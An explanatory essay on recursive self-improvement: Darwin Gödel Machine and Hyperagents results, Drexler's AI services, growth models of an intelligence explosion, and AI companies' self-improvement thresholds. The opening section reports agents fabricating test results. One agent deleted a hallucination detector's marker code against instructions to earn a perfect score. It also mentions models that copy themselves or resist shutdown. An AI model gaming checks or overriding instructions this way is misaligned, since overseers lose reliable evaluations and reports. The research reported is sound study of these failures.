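The Darwin Gödel Machine also found a way to cheat on a test. The agents' language model sometimes made up results for tests it had never run. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these results then became part of the agent's record. The agent later treated its code as having passed.

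Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the system could fix this. They inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. They gave each agent a score of up to 2 for how well it avoided such imitation.

One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector therefore had nothing to find, but the model could still output made-up test results. Another agent's changes did address the problem, but it scored 1.67, so the cheat ranked above the better solution.

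The researchers caught the cheat because the archive records every change. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating happened more often when the agents could see it. In the main benchmark runs, o1 could see the official tests while proposing improvements, so it might have suggested writing the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of that.

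The system keeps agents and favours those with high scores, so a change that raises the score by breaking the detector can spread regardless of what produced it. The episode therefore doesn't show that the agent wanted a high score. Such changes make benchmark scores a weaker test of self-improvement, particularly when the system can edit anything that feeds into the score.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

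The Darwin Gödel Machine works because improving a coding agent is itself a coding task. An agent that became better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily become better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor meant to work outside coding. It combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes in a single program that can edit both, so it no longer needs a fixed procedure for suggesting improvements.

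*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors that changed different parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes into account how productive all of an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents matters most here because it makes more of the improvement process editable.

On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to its predecessor's. Its accuracy at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0% to 71.0%. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving answers in the wrong format. A better comparison is a reviewing agent designed by people, which scored 63.0%. The new system, which nobody had tailored to the task, also at least matched a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to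 it. That version scored 59.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better both at a task and at improving itself. A compiler that compiles itself doesn't meet this definition, because its gains soon shrink to nothing.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested for this directly. They froze the part of the program that makes changes and gave it 50 attempts to produce better agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original version's median improvement was zero. Versions that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics improved the agents substantially, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes changes. These versions had developed a lasting memory and a way to track performance, among other things.

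That is good evidence that a system can improve its ability to improve, but not that its progress accelerates, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their language models stayed frozen, and in the main experiments people still set the tests and the method of choosing parents.

### How deep the changes go

A system can change its prompts (the written instructions a language model receives), its scaffold, its weights, its training method or its hardware. These five levels run roughly from the least resource-intensive to change to the most. The training method includes the learning algorithm, network design and choice of data, and testing a new method can mean training a new model. Changing the hardware can mean designing and manufacturing new chips.

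*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes updates to the parts of a system that carry out a task from updates to the mechanism that produces improvements. A system can have a sophisticated way of improving its prompts, or a crude, fixed way of improving its weights.

| System | Prompts and scaffold | Weights | Training method | Hardware | Way of finding improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
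| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gödel machine, in theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Hyperagents | Yes | No | No | No | Mostly |

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is hard to place in the table because it improves whatever program people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes, the best correct programs go into a database, and the next attempts start from programs in that database. In that paper, people used it to speed up calculations on encrypted data.

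When AlphaEvolve works on a program used to train its own language models, it can improve its own training method, which would reduce the compute needed to train the next models. People still choose the target, so the improvement is not self-directed. The saving happens only once unless it leads to models that are better at finding further savings.

Working systems have so far not combined deep self-modification with flexibility well. AlphaGo Zero changed its weights by a fixed method, while the two coding systems had more freedom in what they changed but did not change their weights. Cost is part of the reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine could run for $22,000 because it never trained a language model, and deeper self-modification would need far more computing power.

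Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" even for shallower changes, such as improving prompts, tools and memory while the model stays frozen (*Compile Once, Run Cheap*, 2026). The same paper describes a five-level scale from Duan and colleagues, which runs from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. Two systems can therefore share the label but differ greatly in what they can change.

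### Whether there has to be a "self"

One objection is that none of these systems improves a "self". Yampolskiy points out that repeated improvement may replace most of a system's original code, which makes it unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests speaking instead of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

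Building a successor is enough for an intelligence explosion. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement in terms of successors, so nothing has to survive from one generation to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) goes further and allows the process to run through several AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. By that standard, models that help build their successors inside companies could take part in an explosion without modifying themselves.

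But the reply makes it more important to define what counts as part of the system. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive as the parts that change, and its language models and test results as outside resources. On that view, the "self" is a small body of Python code that depends on a much larger model made by another company. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent's score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without any further self-modification. The newer model did not help the original agent, so the gain came from the model and the evolved code together. All of that gain counts as self-improvement only if the system includes the Anthropic engineers who built the newer model.

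Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also asks what the "self" is, but he focuses on where the system gets information about what counts as better. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound degrades into noise. Something has to generate a useful signal, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful.

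Building a successor does not answer this objection, because someone or something still has to judge whether the successor is better. But AlphaGo Zero shows that relying on an outside signal need not limit a system. The rules of Go never changed, yet the program could still learn from them long after it had surpassed every human player. It also played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did.

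The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such opponent. A benchmark has a top score, and the system's rules exclude an agent with a perfect score from becoming a parent. The process would stop once every agent solved every task, even if the agents could still improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agents. The system would then need a way to tell which new tasks are worth solving, one the agents could not cheat.

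## Automated research without a single self-improving agent

Most progress in AI comes from research teams rather than from a program that rewrites itself. Some people design training algorithms, others build benchmarks and others work on chips. The technology improves even if none of them becomes any cleverer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) accordingly distinguishes systems that conduct AI research from agents that rewrite their own code. Eric Drexler based a proposal on the same distinction in 2019.

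### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called his proposal Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task for a client, such as translating a document or testing software, and has limited time and computing power to do it.

Drexler argued that AI progress would still speed up further progress without a single self-improving agent. He reasoned that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate and speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do and the work of automating that research. In 2019 programs were already searching for better network designs and training methods, though people had to define what each search could consider. Drexler expected people to do less and less of the technical work and spend more time describing what they wanted and judging the results.

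Suppose one service proposes training algorithms, another tests them, and a third uses the best ones to train replacements for all three. The next proposals come from a better version of the first service, so the process is recursive. But each service stays fixed while it runs and never edits itself. In Drexler's words, "stable systems build stable systems". He thought this kind of research system could build a self-modifying agent if somebody wanted one, but would not need one itself.

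Such a system would only partly meet the four conditions, and mostly as a collection of services. No single service has to be general, but together they must cover every task in AI research, including the creation of new services. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) remarked that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in the name as "general" does in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Self-modification occurs across the technology as a whole. People decide how much computing power each service gets, so the services have no resource control.

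Drexler also argued that the services would have no large goals, because developers who optimise a service for a bounded task will penalise it for wasting computing power on anything else, including plans for world domination. That holds only if the developers notice the waste and the task is bounded. Drexler accepted that organisations using the services might eagerly pursue power and resources. A company that always wants more customers has a large goal, and its services could advance that goal without having it themselves.

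The proposal shows that recursive improvement is possible without a self-improving agent, but it does not show that every use of AI in research is recursive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that many AI research systems make their products more efficient without making the research process that produces them more efficient.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where growth would happen

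In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a system that improved its own intelligence might advance too quickly for anyone else to catch up. Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy, with many organisations each improving part of the technology and getting the rest from others.

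Hanson's case rests on his view that a mind's capability comes mostly from a huge stock of detailed knowledge and skill, and only to a small extent from a few deep insights into how minds work. One team is unlikely to build up such a stock faster than everyone else combined. Its lead should stay limited, because it loses the benefits of trade if it keeps its discoveries secret, and its rivals learn from them if it sells them.

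He estimated that the world economy doubled about once every thousand years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. He thought another such jump might cut the doubling time to weeks or months. Growth that fast would be an explosion by most people's standards, but no single system would have to direct it or own the resources it used.

Yudkowsky replied that AI projects with different designs would struggle to exchange parts of their systems, so each would depend mainly on its own discoveries. Experiments can partly test how easily improvements transfer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved code greatly improved a different language model's performance on one benchmark but barely improved it on another. This is too little evidence to settle the dispute, but it suggests that only some improvements would spread between projects.

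### Whether unified agents would win

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services could replace people at most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. But he expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, because the agents' parts would work together more efficiently and the agents would put more effort into improving themselves.

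One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. Developers could let the services learn how to communicate, but then people might stop understanding what each one was doing. Ngo also noted that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to put them in one system.

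Ngo also worried that a collection of services might turn into something like an agent. A company whose chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice has a reason to do without one. Some service would then have to coordinate the others over long periods, and its owners might give it an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous.

Large language models have since given some support to both Ngo and Drexler. The same model can translate, write programs and design experiments, as one would expect from Ngo's argument about shared abilities. But companies also run many copies of one model, each with its own limited task and tools, much as Drexler described.

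Even if Ngo is right that unified agents win in the end, an intelligence explosion could begin before they arrive. The four conditions would then not be prerequisites, though a system might come to meet them as the explosion continued. If Ngo is right about the pressure to remove people, that could happen without anyone intending to build such a system.

### What growth models measure instead

Economic models of an intelligence explosion describe how much effort goes into research, how much improvement results, and how much that improvement adds to later effort. They represent generality as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and self-modification as the feedback from better AI to more research. They include the amount of computing power but not who owns it. They don't model any system's goals, and assume that someone or something keeps directing the effort at AI research.

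Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that AI can do all the work of AI research and that hardware stays fixed. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for two AI researchers to run on the same hardware.

Later improvements are harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6 and then 18) while the number of researchers only doubles, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is twice as many papers, at which every doubling takes 2 months.

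The returns parameter, *r*, expresses this more generally as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Eth and Davidson also count capability improvements, converting them into the efficiency gain that would have increased research output by the same amount.

If research effort rises in step with efficiency, *r* determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

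1. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Since the total grows by the same factor every time, the effort added during each doubling is also 2^(1/*r*) times the effort added during the previous one.
3. Efficiency has doubled in the meantime, so the AI researchers now do twice as much work per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

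If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take the following times, in months:

| Doubling | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| Total for five | 372 | 60 | 33.7 |

When *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the doubling times 12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … add up to 12 / (1 − 2^(−½)), or about 41 months. Taken literally, this means efficiency would be infinite by then.

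The starting pace matters as well, because growth that is slowing down can still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. The research group Epoch AI put it at 1.4 for image recognition programs, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These fields differ from language model development, and Epoch measured research effort in image recognition only by the number of researchers.

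Eth and Davidson raised the figures to about 1 to 4 to allow for improvements that efficiency measures miss. They then halved the range, to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more hardware every year and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. They put the probability of an explosion from software alone at 30% to 60%, assuming AI could do all AI research and people didn't intervene.

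*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. By the rule above, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last at the central estimate, nearly three times as long at the bottom of the range, and 61% as long at the top. The central estimate is just above the threshold for an explosion. At that estimate, if the first doubling took 12 months, the doubling times would sum to about nine years.

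Using a single value of *r* obscures differences in generality, because it treats enough copies of a weak AI system as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper's model separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do.

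Efficiency and capability each have their own returns, and both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited labour, and AI that can do 90% of them could raise it at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so each one gets less.

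Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). In a simulation that drew values at random to reflect this uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. That figure does not account for the computing power needed for experiments and training new models, so it is not an overall probability.

The model also weakens the generality condition. In Tadepalli's equations, AI never automates all of AI research, but an explosion can still happen if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. The explosion depends on how fast generality increases, and no particular level of generality marks its start.

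### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. AI systems might likewise have to do much more work for each improvement, until progress slowed.

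Growth models already account for ideas becoming harder to find. Even when returns to research (*r*) are 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more effort than the last, but the workforce doubles in the meantime. Thorstad's own example, computer hardware, shows that rising difficulty is not enough to stop growth. Forethought estimates that computing power per dollar has historically doubled about five times for each doubling of hardware research, so returns were far above 1 even as ideas became harder to find. Thorstad needs evidence that returns to AI research will be below 1, and the estimates for software are too uncertain to rule that out.

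He also observes that in chess, Go and weather forecasting, enormous increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, an explosion in computing power might not produce an explosion in intelligence. But this conclusion also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has analysed the mathematics of intelligence explosions, notes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

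In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall focuses on prediction, which he thinks most intelligent behaviour depends on. How well a system predicts depends on its algorithm, data and computing power. Rewriting the algorithm can't supply facts missing from the data, and an algorithm that already uses its data well has little left to gain. Benthall concludes that a system couldn't become vastly more intelligent just by changing its own code, and that data and hardware are the things to watch.

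One reply is that today's algorithms are far from that limit. Forethought estimates that a person learns using about 10²⁴ calculations between birth and adulthood, while the first AI as capable as the best human experts might need 10²⁹. Software could then become 100,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as people do. The comparison relies on a rough estimate of how much calculation a brain performs, and it doesn't address Benthall's point about missing facts. AlphaGo Zero could make its own data only because the rules of Go determine who wins. In fields without such rules, a system may have to wait for real-world events to produce the data it needs.

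*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a more general objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. He sees no reason to expect a critical threshold around human-level intelligence, though proponents of an intelligence explosion often assume there is one. Eth and Davidson make no such assumption about intelligence itself, and place their threshold at the point where AI can do the work of AI researchers. People do that work now, so once AI can match them, they no longer limit how fast the research goes.

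### Whether computing power would run out

AI researchers need both ideas and hardware for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to test something.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily extra thinking can replace computing power in AI research, and got opposite results from two models. In the basic model, extra thinking replaced computing power easily, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. In the alternative model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, extra thinking could hardly replace computing power. The result depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

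Eth and Davidson think AI researchers can often make progress with limited computing power. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch mistakes before running experiments and stop unpromising ones early. They could also concentrate on prompts and scaffolds, which take little computing power to change.

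These replies work better for efficiency than for capability. If the most advanced model becomes ten times larger, a test on a model of last year's size may reveal little about it, and the savings go into running bigger tests. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem and lower *r* partly because of it.

### Three feedback loops

A shortage of chips matters less if AI can also help make more of them. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or produces more chips. It expects companies to automate them in that order, because software research needs no physical work and AI laboratories already have data on how they do it.

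| Loop | Physical requirements | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Existing chips and electricity | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Adapted factories and newly made chips | Many months | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Robots, raw materials and new factories | Years | About 80% | About 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

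The probabilities are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. Chip production has the best chance of accelerating because, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in their design pushes the returns above 1. Forethought thinks the loops would add to one another, so it puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three.

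The loops differ in how much outside cooperation they need. A company with a large data centre could run the software loop on hardware it already has. Better chips would require cooperation from chip designers, equipment makers and factories in several countries. Producing far more chips would also require mines, land and power stations. The loops most likely to accelerate are therefore the ones whose resources would be hardest for a single system to control completely. But the whole economy could supply those resources without any AI system owning anything, as Hanson expected.

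### Why generation time matters

The calculation for *r* = 2 assumed that every small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up research. In practice, an improvement to training has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that with this delay, growth can't reach a vertical asymptote, where it would become infinite in a finite time, unless the time between model generations rapidly approaches zero.

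Efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time if every generation takes at least some minimum time, because only a limited number of generations would fit and each makes a finite improvement. Generation times have to shrink quickly enough for their total to stay finite. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit. But if each takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many fit into a finite time. Efficiency would then reach infinity even if each generation added the same small amount.

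Suppose, in the example with *r* = 2, that improvements come into use only every three months, when a new model finishes training, and that research effort stays constant in between. After 36 months, efficiency is 20 times its starting level, compared with 68 times in the smooth calculation. At 42 months, when the smooth curve has already gone to infinity, efficiency with three-month steps is about 73 times its starting level, and at 48 months it is about 775 times.

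Growth in this version still accelerates. Efficiency roughly doubles in the three months before month 42 and quadruples in the three months before month 48. Each generation brings more doublings than the last, so the doubling time falls toward zero even though the generation time never changes. Ord therefore warns against confusing doubling time with generation time. An intelligence explosion doesn't require a mathematical singularity.

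Eth and Davidson had also considered the delay, and suggested that AI researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. This would work only while *r* stayed above 1 despite the gains spent on speed. They didn't expect the shortening to go on forever, and Ord thinks every route to better AI has some minimum time. Editing a scaffold may take seconds, but a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

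Ord expects the growth rate to rise while AI takes over research from people and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth could continue exponentially at a much higher, steady rate, then level off as the systems approach some limit on intelligence or hardware. Progress would therefore be fastest after the transition from human to machine speed, when the growth rate is no longer rising.

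Ord's result also means that a few years of data can neither confirm nor rule out that growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how returns and generation times behave indefinitely. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, although it looks as if it must. Companies can at least record generation time, and Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report it. Estimates of how strong the feedback was inside those laboratories in 2026 are based mostly on other measures.

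### How fast an explosion has to be

Accelerating growth can be slow. If each doubling took 99% as long as the last, starting from 12 months, the tenth would still take about 11 months. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, sets a demanding standard of research and development at 100 to 1,000 times its normal speed, so that one year would bring a century or more of new science and technology.

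In the smooth example with *r* = 2, progress becomes 100 times as fast as it was at the start once efficiency doubles in less than four days. This first happens at the fifteenth doubling, when software is already more than 16,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. With *r* = 1, progress never reaches that speed, however long growth continues.

Forethought puts the theoretical maximum for AI progress at about 100 times the recent pace, with the computing power available for training effectively doubling every day or so. Goertzel and Loosemore's lowest figure is about the same, although it refers to science and technology in general rather than only AI. A tenfold speed-up would fall far short of their standard, but Ord points out that it would bring a decade of AI progress every year, which could be dangerous even if the pace then stayed constant. Eth and Davidson propose that companies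 avoid exceeding a limit such as five times the recent pace of software progress unless they have precautions in place.

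## The thresholds AI companies set for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's policy sets a similar threshold, also at five times an earlier pace. Like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, OpenAI publishes a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions it will take when a model acquires them. The self-improvement thresholds are meant to trigger those precautions, so they need not mark the start of an intelligence explosion. But to set them, each company has to give some description of what it would observe if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

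### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI treats this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and responds with stricter security controls.

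A model reaches the Critical level when it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must be able to sustain this "for several months".

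At the Critical level, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

Either indicator can be met without the other. A superhuman research agent might cost so much to run that progress hardly sped up. People and AI systems working together might make progress five times as fast while people still did a tenth of the work, which would meet the lagging indicator without full automation. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's statement of September 2026 that "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement was not happening. Even if that is true, a model could have met the lagging indicator.

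These definitions date from April 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the existing framework to rate the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, a category separate from self-improvement.

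### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. In version 3.0, from February, the threshold for AI research was the point at which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April, clarified the definition, which Anthropic said did not significantly change the policy's substance. Understood as a claim about capabilities, the threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

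Researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily double the pace of progress. Suppose a four-week project consists of two weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI doubles the speed of thinking and programming, the project takes three weeks, so progress is only a third faster. Even if thinking and programming took no time, the project would take two weeks, so progress would only double.

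The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for accelerating AI progress and another for replacing researchers. A model reached the "uplift" level if people had used it, or could use it, to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond the rates of 2020 to 2024, for example to twice those rates. It reached the "autonomy" level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI at roughly comparable cost, which excludes a superhuman agent that is too expensive to run.

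| Threshold | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help for researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Replacement of researchers | Human research scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Speed of progress, at five times | 2024 |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Speed of progress or researchers' productivity, at two times | 2018–2024 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift", February 2025 | Speed of progress, for example at two times | 2020–2024 |
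| Google DeepMind, "autonomy", February 2025 | Replacement of a research team | The cost of that team |

### Turning a threshold into calendar time

OpenAI gives the example of a generational improvement sped up to four weeks, which implies that the same step took about 20 weeks in 2024. The framework doesn't define "several months". If it means six months, OpenAI would complete about six and a half such steps, or 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could confirm that it had met the lagging indicator.

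*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, makes a similar calculation but puts the total at about three years. It concludes that OpenAI's threshold is too permissive and points out that Anthropic chose a factor of two. But if Anthropic waited a full year to confirm a doubling, two years' worth of progress would have occurred, not much less than OpenAI's two and a half.

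The difference is much larger if the pace rises gradually. Suppose it doubles every year, starting from the 2024 level. It reaches twice that level after 12 months and five times that level after about 28 months. By then the company has made nearly six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, compared with less than a year and a half's worth when the pace had doubled. Confirming that either threshold has been passed takes additional time.

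Even the starting figure of 20 weeks depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December. It announced o3 about two weeks after that but didn't release it until April 2025. The step from o1 to o3 therefore took between two weeks and seven months, and a fifth of that is between three days and six weeks.

### Years of progress in months

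*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defines an intelligence explosion as a radical acceleration that fits years of AI progress into "months or less". Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

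The cause they describe is the same feedback loop as in the growth models. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, but companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of AI systems that do research in parallel. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, describes one of the paper's scenarios, in which a year's advances take only weeks.

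Two years of progress in six months is a fourfold speedup, and one year of progress in four weeks is a 13-fold speedup. Anthropic's threshold, a twofold speedup, is lower than both. OpenAI's lagging indicator, a fivefold speedup, would fit two years of progress into just under five months, so a company that met it would probably be in an intelligence explosion by the paper's definition. A company could pass Anthropic's threshold well before that, which makes the threshold useful as a warning.

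If progress jumped to five times its old pace and then stayed there, years of progress would fit into months, but progress would no longer be accelerating. The feedback the authors describe could keep the pace rising, though they think an explosion is far from certain. Olson reports that they accept limited computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs could prevent one.

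### Thresholds without resource control or large goals

None of these thresholds requires a system to control its own resources or have a large goal. Full automation of AI research does require generality and self-direction, since researchers have to choose which experiments to run. A threshold based only on speed requires neither. A program that only found faults in training data could meet such a threshold if it doubled the pace of progress, even if people made every decision. The paper recommends that companies report whether and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, which would provide information about self-direction that a measure of speed cannot.

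OpenAI covers resource control in a separate category called Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. This category concerns a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire the resources it needs to keep running and grow, and commit illegal acts serious enough to cause severe harm. It applies whether the model follows instructions or acts on its own initiative, so the model doesn't need a goal of its own.

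OpenAI used to treat replication and self-improvement as parts of one category, Model Autonomy. It separated them in 2025 because it thought self-improvement posed a distinct risk and needed different tests. It set formal thresholds for self-improvement but left replication for further research, because it had not yet fully worked out how replication could cause harm.

If an intelligence explosion requires all four conditions, OpenAI could halt development at the Critical level before an explosion was possible. If it doesn't, anyone waiting for a system to buy its own computers or pursue a limitless goal might recognise an explosion too late. The thresholds aren't evidence for either possibility, because they reflect only what companies think deserves precautions. The companies may have left out resource control and goal direction because they supply the resources and goals themselves.

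### Baselines, causes and measurement error

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple, so two companies that both promise to act when the pace of AI progress doubles could act at very different points. Suppose AI progressed by one unit a year from 2018 to 2023 and by two units in 2024. The average for 2018 to 2024 is then about 1.14 units a year. Twice that average is about 2.3 units, only 14% above the 2024 pace, while twice the 2024 pace is four units.

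A fixed baseline also becomes harder to use as time passes. Some of OpenAI's current researchers didn't work there in 2024, so they have no 2024 baseline of their own. Companies' budgets and chip supplies have changed since then too.

OpenAI's lagging indicator counts only an improvement that the model causes, but the framework gives no method for separating the model's contribution from other causes. A company could randomly assign some teams to work without AI for a month and compare their progress with that of other teams. The result would probably understate AI's contribution, because the teams without AI would still use code that AI had written earlier. The GovAI paper proposes that companies report how they allocate research spending, which would at least help outsiders judge how much of a speed-up came from spending.

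Progress is also hard to measure precisely. The critique of OpenAI's threshold cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because the top of that range is about three times the bottom, the critique suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the uncertainty.

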